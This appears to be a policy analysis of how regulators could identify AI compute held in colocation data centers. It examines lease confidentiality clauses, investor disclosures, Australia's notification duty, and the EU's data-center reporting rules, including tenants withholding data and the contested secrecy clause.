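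Under that clause, neither side may reveal the terms of the lease without the other's written consent, except when applicable law or a court ruling requires it, when securities law makes it advisable, or for "valid business, legal and accounting purposes". "Applicable law" includes regulations, orders and directives from any authority that has jurisdiction over the property, now or in the future. A reporting law passed after the lease was signed would count, as would a formal order from the agency enforcing it. The landlord does not have to warn Rackspace first. If the landlord reveals too much, Rackspace can ask a court to stop it but cannot claim damages.

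The confidentiality clause protects only the terms of the lease, which include the tenant's name and reserved power but not meter readings. The landlord could therefore arguably give a regulator power readings without the tenant's consent, unless another agreement forbade it.

Other contracts have stricter conditions. The terms between Equinix, a large colocation operator, and London's transport authority, TfL, allow disclosure when a law, regulation or order from a governmental body requires it, but the disclosing party must first take steps to keep the information confidential where practicable. Under the same terms, putting equipment in an Equinix building does not count as disclosing the information on it to Equinix.

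Under a letter agreement between Applied Digital and CoreWeave, filed as Applied Digital's *Exhibit 10.4* (2025), a company that SEC rules require to disclose something about the other must send it a draft at least two business days beforehand. The other company then has one business day to comment. The disclosing company must correct material errors but can reject other suggestions. This clause restricts only public statements, so it would not stop a confidential report to a regulator, although the redacted clause in the lease might.

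The exception for legal requirements doesn't apply when an official informally asks a landlord for a list of tenants, because no law requires the landlord to answer. Under the Rackspace clause, the landlord could argue that good relations with a regulator are a valid business purpose, but the tenant could dispute that. A voluntary reporting scheme has the same problem, so each landlord would need its tenants' consent or a generous reading of its contracts.

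The letter between Applied Digital and CoreWeave also allows disclosure "only to the extent legally required". Under such wording, a landlord required to report megawatts could not also volunteer the tenant's delivery dates. A regulator would therefore do best with a binding rule that lists every figure it wants. That rule would let the landlord report what it knows, but it would not make the tenant supply more, as the European Union found when tenants refused to provide data.

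### What investors can already work out

Applied Digital redacted the rent in its August lease, but it had already published enough to estimate the rent on two earlier leases. In June, Applied Digital (2025) announced that CoreWeave would lease 250 MW at Ellendale for about 15 years, for about $7 billion in total revenue. CoStar's *North Dakota data center deal stands out by disclosing $7 billion* called this a rare disclosure for a commercial deal. The revenue works out to about $156 per kilowatt per month.

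Other deals allow the same calculation. Cipher Mining agreed to provide Fluidstack with 168 MW in Colorado City, Texas, over ten years for about $3 billion, according to *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack* by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Cipher. Galaxy, a cryptocurrency company, is converting Helios, a former bitcoin mine in West Texas, into a data center. CoreWeave has committed to 526 MW there, and Galaxy expects average revenue of more than $1 billion a year, according to The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* (2026).

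| Landlord and site | Tenant | IT power | Disclosed revenue | Average per kW per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital, Ellendale (two leases) | CoreWeave | 250 MW | $7 billion over 15 years | $156 |
| Cipher, Colorado City | Fluidstack | 168 MW | $3 billion over 10 years | $149 |
| Galaxy, Helios | CoreWeave | 526 MW | More than $1 billion a year | At least $158 |

The revenue may include services besides rent, and the averages don't show yearly increases. Still, the three results are within about 6% of each other, so anyone negotiating a similar lease has a good idea of the price.

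Investors can also add up a tenant's leases. CoreWeave has leased 400 MW across three buildings at Ellendale, 526 MW at Helios and the 590 MW that Core Scientific expects to deliver by early 2027. The total is about 1,500 MW from three landlords, though much of it is not yet in service. Fluidstack has leased at least 613 MW from TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, another bitcoin miner. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025) puts the Hut 8 lease at 245 MW.

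Anyone adding up these figures has to check that they measure the same thing. Galaxy describes the first phase at Helios as both 200 MW of gross power and 133 MW of IT load. Treating the gross figure as IT load would overstate the tenant's computing capacity by half.

The filings contain much less information about utilization. Core Scientific's $6.3 million in passed-through power fees for the last quarter of 2025 gives a rough idea of energy use. At an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 126 GWh, an average of 57 MW. At 4 cents, the average would be 71 MW.

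US accounting standards require a public company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. The company must state the amount and which part of its business earned it, but does not have to name the customer. It must count companies it knows are under common control as one customer, so moving a lease to a subsidiary should not hide the tenant's importance. Until 2020, a separate SEC rule required companies to name a customer of this size if losing it would seriously harm them. The SEC replaced that rule with a more general requirement that companies describe their dependence on certain customers when it is material.

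The 10% threshold depends on the landlord's revenue, so it is a poor measure of a tenant's computing capacity. At the Ellendale price, a tenant would reach the threshold with about 5 MW if the landlord's annual revenue were $100 million, but would need about 290 MW if it were $5.5 billion, roughly Digital Realty's revenue in 2024. By the estimate for B200 chips using 8-bit numbers, a tenant with 290 MW could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five days. The largest landlords can therefore have tenants big enough for frontier training without having to disclose them under this rule.

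Digital Realty discloses more than the rule requires. Its annual reports list its 20 largest customers, with the number of locations each one uses, the revenue it brings in and the average time left on its leases. The list has named some customers, such as Oracle and IBM, but identified others only by descriptions such as "Fortune 50 Software Company" and "Social Content Platform". Investors can guess who these are, but the list does not show which buildings each customer uses or its capacity in megawatts.

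A privately owned landlord generally has none of these duties unless it sells securities to the public, but its tenants may still appear in other records. The City of Lancaster's *Lancaster CBA Draft* (2025), a draft agreement with the developer of planned data centers in Pennsylvania, names CoreWeave as the first tenant of one building. A license file at Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency includes a summary of a lease between an investment fund and Amazon for a building in Leixlip. A letter from CyrusOne, which investors took private in 2022, similarly identifies Amazon as the tenant of a building in Dublin.

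Officials in other places keep such details out of public files. The public copy of the Utah Public Service Commission's *Amended and Restated Power Purchase Agreement* (2026), a contract to supply a data center in Eagle Mountain, leaves the names of the buyer and seller blank. The Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *SV RNO Property Owner 1 LLC Board Packet* (2026) shows that a developer asked the state for confidential treatment in December 2025. So what the public can learn about a private landlord's tenants depends partly on which permits or incentives the project needed, and on local rules about disclosing them.

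### What tenants want to protect

The redactions in the leases suggest why tenants would object to reporting.

Disclosing **expansion plans** can warn competitors that a company is about to grow and lead nearby landowners to raise their prices. Some plans are already public. The Hut 8 lease gives Fluidstack a right of first offer on up to 1,000 MW more at the same campus. TeraWulf disclosed that its broker would receive about $20 million extra if Fluidstack leased more capacity by March 2026, so investors could see that the companies were considering it. A regulator interested in current training could ask only about capacity that is already energized.

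Chip purchases are easy to estimate from the power a tenant leases. At 2.35 kW of IT power for each B200, the 150 MW Ellendale lease could support about 64,000 of them. A competitor that also knew the delivery date could estimate when CoreWeave would need the chips, and a chip supplier could judge how urgently it needed them.

Product timing is a stronger reason to keep utilization data secret. An AI developer's rivals would like to know when a new cluster started running, or when a long, steady load ended, because a new model might follow a few months later. This matters more for a building used by one developer than for a cloud site with hundreds of customers.

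Bargaining position depends on rent, the lease's end date and how much capacity is idle. Some rent information is already public, but idle capacity usually isn't. If CoreWeave's customers learned that a third of a site was unused, they could demand a discount. A landlord that learned a tenant was short of space could ask for higher rent at renewal. A regulator that wants to know about AI training does not need the rent or the end date, so it could avoid some of this risk by not collecting them.

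CoreWeave's lease bars Applied Digital from selling a controlling interest in the landlord to any company on CoreWeave's list of competitors. It also forbids the landlord to name the building after a competitor.

All four objections are strong arguments against publishing data by tenant and site, but weaker ones against a confidential filing, which rivals, suppliers and landlords would not normally see. Some risk remains, since officials can leak data or take jobs in the industry, and a government may be negotiating to buy computing from the companies that report to it. Public bodies may also have to release documents under freedom-of-information laws, and TfL's Equinix contract is online in redacted form. The protection companies get depends on secrecy rules, which differ between countries.

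Security is a more serious objection to a confidential filing. An attacker who knew which building housed a particular AI developer's chips, and how the building's backup power worked, could plan sabotage or choose whom to bribe. Outsiders can already find many large sites in satellite images, so keeping an address secret achieves little. A government database linking hundreds of addresses to tenants would be more useful to an attacker, and stealing it might be easier than gathering the same information site by site. The regulator could reduce the damage from a theft by not asking for floor plans or details of backup systems and access arrangements, which it doesn't need to estimate computing capacity.

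### Australia's duty to tell the provider

A reporting law can't make a landlord report what it doesn't know. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 addresses a similar problem. It covers companies such as banks, hospitals and energy suppliers, as well as the businesses that store their data. A data-storage provider may not know that a customer runs critical infrastructure, or that the provider's own servers hold data essential to that work.

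The Act therefore puts a duty on the customer. If a company responsible for a critical infrastructure asset becomes aware that a commercial provider is storing or processing its "business critical data", section 12F(3), as it stood after amendments in 2024, requires the company to take reasonable steps to inform the provider as soon as practicable. The company can face a civil penalty if it does not. Business critical data includes personal information on at least 20,000 people and the information needed to operate the asset.

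The notice can give the provider new legal duties. A data center serving a critical-infrastructure company counts as a critical asset under section 12F only if the provider operating it knows that the center mainly provides this kind of service. Once the provider knows, it may have to give the government information for a register of critical assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk-management program. The customer doesn't have to reveal the data itself or how much computing it uses.

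A similar duty for AI could require a developer to tell its computing provider when it planned a training run above a set size. Under the Australian rule, a customer only has to notify its direct service provider, so the information would not have to reach a colocation landlord. If OpenAI uses the chips at Denton, it would tell CoreWeave, but CoreWeave would have no duty to tell Core Scientific. For the landlord to be told, an AI rule would have to require each company in the chain to pass the notice on.

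The notice could give only the developer's name, the site and the fact that a run would exceed the threshold. It would still rely on the developer's honesty, but the regulator could compare it with the landlord's record of reserved power and the cloud company's record of chips. A developer that hid a large run would risk being caught through those records and would face a penalty for failing to give notice.

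## The European Union's attempt to collect data from colocation tenants

Australia required the customer to give notice. In 2024, the European Union instead required colocation landlords to report how much computing equipment their tenants had installed, but did not require the tenants to tell them. The rule was meant to save energy and water, not to monitor AI. Its results still matter for AI reporting because landlords across the EU had to ask their tenants about their equipment, and several of the largest tenants refused to answer.

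### What landlords have to report

The reporting duty comes from the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. The European Commission set out the details in Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which also defines colocation. The duty applies to data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for about 213 B200 chips, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Any site that could host a frontier training run is far above that threshold.

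The operator of the building files the report. An operator with several sites files one for each, and operators that share a campus each report on their own data center. The first reports, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due every 15 May. Operators send them to a European database, through a national system if their country has one.

Annex I of the regulation covers the site's identity: its name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date, plus the level of backup in its power and cooling systems. Annex II lists the measurements. Many of them concern water, waste heat and renewable energy, but some describe computing:

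| Figure | What it measures | Where a colocation landlord gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | Nominal demand of all the equipment in the rooms, averaged over the year if it changed | Tenants, though the landlord may give the building's rated load if it can't find out |
| IT energy | Electricity that reaches the IT equipment in a year, normally read at the backup power units | Its own meters |
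| Server capacity | Performance rating of the servers in place on 31 December | Tenants |
| Storage capacity | Petabytes in the storage equipment in place on 31 December | Tenants |
| Data traffic | Bandwidth of the connections, and data in and out over the year | Tenants, telecom companies or its own equipment |

Neither annex has a field for a tenant's name or for an individual tenant's power, floor area or servers, and landlords fill in the same form regardless of how many tenants they have.

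If Denton were in Europe, Core Scientific would name itself as the operator and report one figure for installed IT power and one for the year's energy use. An official could use those two numbers to calculate the average power drawn as a share of installed power. But the filing would not show that the machines belonged to CoreWeave or that OpenAI might be using them.

The duty to report also depends on who runs the building. A cloud company has to file for machines in its own building, but if it moves them into a leased hall, only the landlord has to file.

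### How landlords were to get tenants' figures

The Commission knew that landlords would not have the server and storage figures. Article 3(3) of the regulation allows them to gather data from their customers, "if necessary, by setting up an anonymous internal reporting mechanism". The article does not explain how this would work. Presumably tenants would enter their figures anonymously, and the landlord would report the total.

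That could work in a retail building with fifty tenants, but in a building with one tenant, the total is that tenant's figure, and everyone involved knows whose it is. Withholding names also makes errors harder to find, because the landlord can't check an anonymous figure against a lease or ask the sender about it.

The regulation made the task easier in three other ways:

- **New equipment only.** Landlords had to count only servers and storage installed after the regulation took effect in June 2024.
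- **Extrapolation.** A landlord with figures for at least 90% of the new servers, measured by their installed power, could scale them up to 100%.
- **Partial coverage.** For the first two rounds, a landlord that could not gather enough data could report what it had and estimate the percentage of the computer-room floor that the data covered.

Floor area is a poor measure of how much computing is missing from a landlord's report. A building might have 10,000 square meters of computer rooms, all filled with new equipment. Ordinary tenants occupy 9,000 square meters at 0.8 kW per square meter, roughly what the median figures from the first round imply. An AI company occupies the other 1,000 at 6.7 kW per square meter, the density of CoreWeave's halls at Ellendale. The ordinary tenants account for 7.2 MW of IT power and the AI company for 6.7 MW. If only the AI company refuses to answer, the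 landlord can truthfully report 90% coverage while leaving out almost half the building's IT power.

The landlord could not extrapolate in this case, because the tenants who answered have only 52% of the power. Any one tenant with more than a tenth of the new servers' power can block extrapolation by not answering.

In the first round, operators that could not measure energy or water use for technical reasons could leave those figures out and explain why. The list of permitted omissions did not include traffic data, but landlords could take traffic figures from any reasonably reliable source, including telecom companies.

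### The first round

The consultancy EY and two research institutes analyzed the results in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). By 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, 770 data centers had reported, or 35% of the 2,199 that the assessment estimated were in the EU.

In their conclusion they call this 35% of "eligible" data centers, but nobody knows how many are eligible. Only 608 of the 770 reported more than 500 kW of installed power. The estimate of 2,199 came mainly from Data Center Map, an online directory where operators list their own sites, and it did not separate sites above the 500 kW threshold from those below it. No country could supply a full count of its own data centers. A regulator can't follow up on a missing report from a data center it doesn't know exists, so it would need a list of sites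 before it could compile a list of tenants.

Reporting rates were 73% in Germany, 50% in France, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden, while six countries contributed no usable data. Enforcement may explain part of the difference. *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, an Uptime Institute analysis (Dietrich, 2025), found in February 2025 that 21 of the 27 member countries had not yet passed the national laws needed for reporting. Of the six that had, only Germany and the Netherlands had penalties for failing to comply. Those two countries together account for 420 reports from an estimated 648 sites, a rate of 65%, compared with 23% across the other 25 countries.

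Penalties are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Germany also requires smaller sites to report, down to 300 kW, and Ireland was struggling to set up a system for collecting the data.

Only 55 of the reporting sites had more than 10 MW, the size most relevant to AI training. Four of them were in Ireland and two in Sweden. In the Netherlands, 31 of the 85 reporting sites do not appear in any size category, which the consultants attributed to operators not disclosing their installed power.

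Colocation sites made up 54% of the data centers that reported. The consultants scored completeness and quality for all types of site together, so their scores don't show whether colocation landlords did worse than companies that run their own machines (enterprise sites). In Germany, by the consultants' count, 99 of an estimated 203 colocation sites reported, a lower share than for enterprise sites (95 of 158) but a higher share than for co-hosting sites (36 of 168). This comparison is weak because the three types account for only 230 of Germany's 335 reports.

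The consultants also left server capacity, storage capacity and traffic out of their analysis. They chose indicators that they needed to calculate efficiency and that raised no privacy concerns. The study therefore does not measure how often landlords got data from their tenants.

Nearly all sites reported the figures that a landlord can usually supply alone. About 96% gave a usable entry for IT energy and 94% for installed IT power. But many of the numbers were wrong. The consultants checked each site's figures against plausible ranges and judged 76.8% of sites reliable overall. A site could be judged reliable without passing every check, since the consultants flagged 151 sites overall but 183 on one check alone.

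That check was on full-load hours, normally a year's energy divided by the site's power. Full-load hours are the closest measure in the data to a utilization rate, but this check had the lowest score of the four, with 68.7% of sites judged reliable. A site at full power all year would reach 8,760 hours. Many of the flagged sites had either more hours than that, which is impossible, or fewer than 50, about two days at full power.

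The average site reported 17,075 kW of installed IT power and 15.5 GWh of IT energy, which suggests that data centers drew only 10% of their installed power. The medians, 1,287 kW and 5.4 GWh, suggest about 48%, which fits the 40% to 60% that Uptime Institute considers typical. A few very large errors, such as watts entered as kilowatts, could account for the difference, and the Commission's software had no automatic checks to catch them. A regulator that wanted utilization data would need such checks from the start.

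### Why tenants' data was missing

According to Dietrich, several large hyperscalers refused to give their data to either the database or their landlords, and told landlords not to report on any building where they were the sole tenant. Uptime Institute told the Commission in a briefing that landlords had cited instructions from at least two such tenants as the reason for treating all data on a building as confidential.

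Instructions to landlords to withhold data did more damage than tenants' refusals to provide it. If a tenant refuses to list its servers, the form is incomplete, but the landlord can still report energy use from its own meters. If the landlord withholds everything, the regulator loses the energy data too. The affected buildings each had a single very large tenant, and such buildings are the most likely places in the colocation market to find a frontier training run.

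A landlord that obeyed a tenant's instruction to withhold data probably broke the regulation, which requires the operator to report. Leases usually allow disclosures that the law requires. But in most countries the landlord faced no penalty for withholding the data, and it had reason to please a tenant that might be paying all of the building's rent. Neither of Uptime's accounts shows how many landlords obeyed.

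Some landlords asked for contract clauses that would require tenants to supply data and help with compliance, but several hyperscalers and corporate tenants rejected these clauses. According to Uptime Institute, some tenants refused them in both existing and future contracts, saying they had no legal obligation to share the data.

Dietrich calls it a mistake to believe that compliance is the landlord's job alone. That is right in practice, since the landlord can't report servers it knows nothing about. But the tenants have the better legal argument, because the Commission names data-center operators as the reporting entities and no article of the regulation requires a colocation customer to give its landlord anything.

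Tenants also worried about who would see the data, because the Netherlands had published the forms it received.

Uptime's evidence comes largely from conversations with data-center operators, who have a reason to blame their tenants. But the European Commission's consultants reached a similar conclusion. They found that many landlords had no direct access to data about tenants' servers, and that service agreements and confidentiality clauses commonly stopped them from sharing it without consent. They also listed causes unrelated to tenants, such as late national systems and failed bulk uploads. It is unknown how much of the missing 65% each cause explains.

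Uptime Institute found that Microsoft and Google had filed incomplete or incorrect forms even for data centers they owned and ran themselves in the Netherlands. One colocation company combined nine data centers into a single report, which made it impossible to see how much power each one used. Another told Dietrich that it was considering sending its tenants a general letter asking for their data and hoping nobody would reply.

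### Figures that landlords could not check or add up

Even when tenants cooperated, landlords often couldn't tell whether their answers were right. Uptime Institute says landlords had no means to verify server capacity, storage capacity or traffic. This is slightly too strong for server capacity, since a landlord that had reserved 1 MW for a tenant would notice if the tenant claimed to be running 42,500 B200s there. But the landlord could not detect a tenant that reported fewer chips than it had, which is the error an AI regulator would worry about.

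The measure of server capacity was also a bad fit for AI. The regulation relies on a standard test, the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), which runs sample tasks on a server's CPUs and counts how many transactions they complete per second. AI servers do most of their work on GPUs, whose speed is measured in arithmetic operations per second. The database had only one field for a whole building's server capacity, but adding SERT transactions to GPU operations produces a meaningless number because they are different units. The European Commission's consultants agreed that the measure may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU servers.

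Uptime Institute proposed separate fields for the two kinds of server, with GPU capacity in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. This would be the most useful number on the form for an AI regulator, because it combines the first two terms of the compute-accounting formula, the number of chips and their peak rate. The form would have to specify the number format, because a B200's peak rate is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

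Even Equinix, one of the largest colocation operators, gave its tenants the wrong definitions when it told them they had to supply the data, Dietrich reported. For servers, it asked for efficiency, in transactions per second per watt, but the regulation requires performance, in transactions per second.

Suppose a tenant has 100 servers, each of which completes 20,000 transactions per second and draws 500 watts. It should report a capacity of 2 million transactions per second. If it followed Equinix's instructions, it would instead report 40 transactions per second per watt. A tenant with 1,000 of the same servers would also report 40, so the figure doesn't show how much computing a tenant has.

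Equinix made a different mistake with storage, asking for the capacity of the drives inside servers when the regulation covers drives in dedicated storage equipment. A tenant with 5 petabytes in storage cabinets and 1 petabyte in its servers would have reported 1 petabyte instead of 5. Equinix identified the traffic figures correctly but did not explain how to measure them.

Better instructions could prevent such mistakes. The European Commission now offers a user manual, a guide for reporters and answers to common questions, but the current versions date from September 2025, after the deadlines for the first two rounds.

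### Letting tenants file directly

Uptime's main proposal was that the company operating the servers should send its capacity figures directly to the national or European database, rather than through its landlord. In Dietrich's version, the company would file under a unique anonymous identifier and divide its figures among the buildings it uses, each with its own anonymous identifier. The duty would apply above a threshold of 100 to 250 kW of installed equipment. Uptime Institute's briefing suggests 200 or 250 kW of nameplate power, which corresponds to an actual draw of roughly 80 to 150 kW.

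The proposal answers the tenants' legal argument by giving them the duty to report. It would also remove the odd difference between owned and leased buildings, since a cloud company would report its servers in both. But it might not persuade the hyperscalers to report. Some had refused to send data to either the database or their landlords, so the Commission would still need penalties and a promise of secrecy that tenants believed.

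At a site like Denton, Core Scientific would report the building's power and energy, and CoreWeave would report the servers. If tenants also had to declare their nameplate power, the regulator could compare the two filings.

Suppose a landlord reports 52.6 GWh of IT energy for the year, an average of 6 MW, and the tenants in that building declare equipment with a nameplate power of 4 MW. Equipment can't draw more than its nameplate power for a whole year, so the tenants have left out at least 2 MW. But if they declare 7 MW, the numbers are consistent, even though the building could contain 12 MW of equipment running at half its nameplate power. The undeclared 5 MW could be about 2,100 B200s. The comparison would therefore catch a tenant that declared almost nothing, but not one that left out a moderate share of its chips.

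The threshold is low enough that a tenant staying under it would need a long time to train a large model. A tenant with 250 kW could run about 106 B200s, which would need around 600 days to perform 10^25 operations. A developer would need at least seven installations of that size to finish in 90 days. If the threshold applied to each building separately, a developer could avoid reporting by spreading its chips over seven or more buildings, although slow connections between them would make training harder. A threshold based on a company's total capacity in the EU would close this loophole.

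Anonymity is harder to reconcile with AI oversight. If a company used the same identifier everywhere, the regulator could add up its capacity across landlords without knowing its name. A developer that leased 25 MW from each of four landlords would appear as one tenant with 100 MW. But the regulator could not question that tenant, or fine it for a false report, unless an official could look up its name. Dietrich does not say who would hold the list matching identifiers to names. The identifier would also hide very little in a building with one well-known tenant.

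Direct filing would also leave two of the gaps in the landlord's reporting unfilled. If the company that operates the servers is a GPU cloud, its customers would still not appear. And because server capacity is counted on 31 December, it doesn't show how heavily the chips were used during the year or include any that a tenant removed in November.

### The 2026 revision

The Commission chose to simplify the form instead. In March 2026 it published a draft revision, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), which would use the reported data to give each data center a public label, much like the energy labels on refrigerators. Colocation landlords would still have to collect server and storage figures from their customers. The draft did not "address IT infrastructure efficiency", according to Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026).

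The draft changed the rules on tenants' data in two main ways. First, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) deleted the traffic figures. The Commission explained that the label would not use them and that some parts of the industry had trouble reporting them. (The draft's main text still let operators omit the deleted figures for the first three rounds, apparently a leftover from an earlier version.)

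Second, the draft removed the time limit on the floor-area estimate. The 2024 regulation let landlords report partial coverage only in the first two rounds, while the draft let them do so every year, with no minimum coverage. A landlord whose only tenant refused to cooperate could presumably report 0% coverage indefinitely. The draft kept the anonymous mechanism, and tenants still had no duty to answer.

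Other changes in the draft would affect what a regulator could learn from the data:

- **Location.** Operators would report a statistical region instead of a municipality, so it would be harder to match a filing to a building.
- **Checks.** The database would warn users about illogical entries, which should catch many of the impossible full-load hours. Operators would also state whether an outside body had certified their reporting.
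- **Planned sites.** Operators could voluntarily register data centers that had not opened yet, with the performance they expected after two years.
- **Defense.** Data centers that exclusively support defense or civil protection would not report.

The Commission published a second draft in July. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the main differences from the March draft, mentions no change to the rules on tenants' server figures. It does say that operators would have to measure IT energy at the rack. A rack in a colocation building normally belongs to one tenant, so a landlord could calculate each tenant's energy use by adding up the readings from that tenant's racks. The regulation would still require only the building's total, but a future rule on major tenants' energy use would require no new equipment.

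The label gives landlords a new reason to report. It grades each site from A to G on water use and on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total energy divided by its IT energy. A landlord can measure both kinds of energy, so it can get a PUE grade without its tenants' help. Linklaters expects the label to influence lending and public contracts, which would raise a landlord's cost of following a tenant's instruction to file nothing.

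Tenants can still affect the grade. In the first round, colocation sites had an average PUE of 1.43, which would earn a D, while co-hosting sites averaged 1.24, a B. The European Commission's consultants suggest this is partly because landlords cannot control how much of their capacity tenants use. A half-empty hall still needs cooling and backup power. Landlords that want a better grade will therefore have a reason to find out their tenants' utilization, but the label does not reward them for reporting their tenants' servers.

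The final version appeared on 21 September 2026 as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). An industry association's response that day, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* by Peters (2026), described the scheme as adopted, while The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) called it proposed. Both descriptions are fair because, after the Commission adopts this kind of regulation, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have two months to examine it.

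If neither institution objected or asked for more time within two months of 21 September, that is, by late November, the regulation would take effect 20 days after its publication in the EU's Official Journal, normally in mid-December at the earliest. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. If the final text kept the March wording on server capacity, landlords' reports for 2026, due in May 2027, could again leave out any tenant that refused to answer.

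The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028. According to Linklaters, it will then consider adding indicators of IT equipment performance and having outsiders audit some of the data.

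## Who may read the reports: the EU secrecy clause and Dutch publication

Some tenants feared, with reason, that their figures would become public. The 2024 EU regulation made each site's figures confidential, but that same year the Netherlands began posting operators' forms on a government website.

### What officials see and what the public sees

Under Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, each national government can read every filing from its own territory, and the Commission can read all of them. The public gets only totals and averages for each country and for the EU.

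The public totals cover the number of sites and their installed IT power, energy use and water use. The Commission also publishes average efficiency ratios by type and size of data center, but only for categories with at least three sites. That minimum does not apply to the totals, so in a country with two reporting sites, each operator could subtract its own figures from the totals to learn the other's. The Commission publishes no totals for server capacity, storage or traffic.

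Article 5(5) also requires the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It classes this information as commercially confidential under Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access to documents held by EU institutions, and Directive 2003/4, which governs access to environmental information held by national authorities. A journalist who asks for one building's energy use should therefore expect a refusal. "All information" includes even the operator's name and the municipality, which anyone could learn by visiting the site.

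The clause would not bar an AI regulator inside the Commission from reading the reports. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, and Article 5 does not reserve the data for energy officials. Commins and Irion (2025), in *Towards Planet Proof Computing*, note that the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider the energy used in training when it decides whether a model poses "systemic risk". A building's annual energy use would help little with that decision, since the form does not name the tenants. A national AI regulator would also lack filings from other countries, because its government can't see them.

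### How the clause entered the text

The European Commission's December 2023 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... on the first phase of the establishment*, already limited the public database to totals. It had no clause about requests and would have required colocation operators to file and publish their figures.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each sent the Commission comments on the draft in early 2024. Both proposed the same new article, which would make all information on individual data centers confidential. The Commission's final text, published in March, included it almost word for word. Schmidt later told Jahangir (2026), in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box*,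 that the Commission had changed a few words and corrected a typo. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, based on joint research with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that recital 12, which gives the legal reasoning for the clause, also closely followed Microsoft's wording.

The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official who declined to be named added that the Commission had analyzed the feedback and adopted a text reflecting it. The Commission's account fairly describes what the database shows the public, but the December draft did not tell officials to refuse requests.

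The industry was worried about access requests. In the passages that AlgorithmWatch quotes or describes, DigitalEurope warned that competitors and campaign groups could use these requests to obtain the data, and Microsoft gave a similar warning about campaign groups. Neither passage explains how a competitor would profit from knowing a site's annual energy or water use. A competitor could plausibly profit if the building has one tenant, because energy use reveals how heavily that tenant runs its machines, but this doesn't apply to a retail building with a hundred tenants.

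Microsoft has also mentioned security, without describing a particular risk. The argument is reasonable for the form's questions about backup systems, but the year's water consumption would probably be of little use to a saboteur.

According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. Schmidt objected that reporting is compulsory, so the remedy for operators who stop is enforcement. He said the national authorities he contacted had brought very few enforcement cases. In early 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them of their duty to keep the data confidential. Schmidt said the Commission had by then received several requests and refused them all.

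### The case for judging each request

Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. They were particularly concerned that it could breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information and binds the EU and its member countries. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, said he could not recall a comparable case.

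Both access laws let officials withhold information to protect commercial interests, but neither makes refusal automatic. Under Regulation 1049/2001, an EU institution must still release a document if there is an overriding public interest in doing so. Directive 2003/4 requires national authorities to weigh the public interest against the company's interest in each case, and they cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions into the environment. Kristina Irion, an information-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Article 5(5) instead makes every figure for every site confidential in advance.

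AlgorithmWatch also argues that the regulation contradicts the law it implements. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires governments to make operators publish their data, except for information that trade-secret and confidentiality laws protect. Recital 12 of the regulation cites this exception, adds that the EU database should be public only in aggregate, and on these grounds treats all individual records as confidential. This goes too far, because some of the figures are not trade secrets and a rule about what the database displays doesn't determine what an official must release on request.

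The Commission could defend the clause as a rebuttable presumption of confidentiality. EU courts have let institutions presume that certain kinds of files, such as those from merger reviews, are confidential as a group, provided that requesters can try to rebut the presumption. Article 5(5) refers to the part of Regulation 1049/2001 that contains the public-interest test, so a court could read the clause this way. Requesters would then have to argue for each release, but they could sometimes win.

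For other industries, by contrast, Commins and Irion describe an EU Industrial Emissions Portal that will show environmental data for individual installations from 2028. The related emissions rules cover combustion plants with more than 50 MW of heat input, which could include a large data center's backup generators.

### Tenants' names and capacity

The Aarhus argument is strongest for energy and water use. EU law lists energy among the factors that can make information "environmental". But electricity use is not itself an emission, so officials could still weigh a company's interests against disclosure.

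A tenant's name contains no information about the environment. Allocated capacity is less clear-cut, because a campaigner could argue that a lease for 100 MW indicates how much electricity a site will need. But the tenant may never draw that much, and an official could also release a building's total capacity without revealing each tenant's share. An AI regulator that collected names and allocated capacity would therefore have a better case for secrecy than the Commission has for energy data.

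Even so, a regulator could not promise tenants that none of their data would be released. Regulation 1049/2001 covers all documents that EU institutions hold, whether or not they concern the environment, so the regulator would still need a reason to refuse each request. Releasing only environmental data could also reveal a tenant's utilization. If Denton were in Europe and a public record gave its annual IT energy as 1,150 GWh, anyone could calculate an average draw of 131 MW, half of the site's estimated 262 MW. Removing CoreWeave's name from the record would protect very little, since the company is known to run the machines there.

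### Challenges to the clause

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause "unlawful" and asked the Commission to delete it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). Their letter cited the ten scholars and the Commission's email to national authorities. The letter had no legal force, and although Parliament can reject a regulation of this kind, it can't strike out a single clause.

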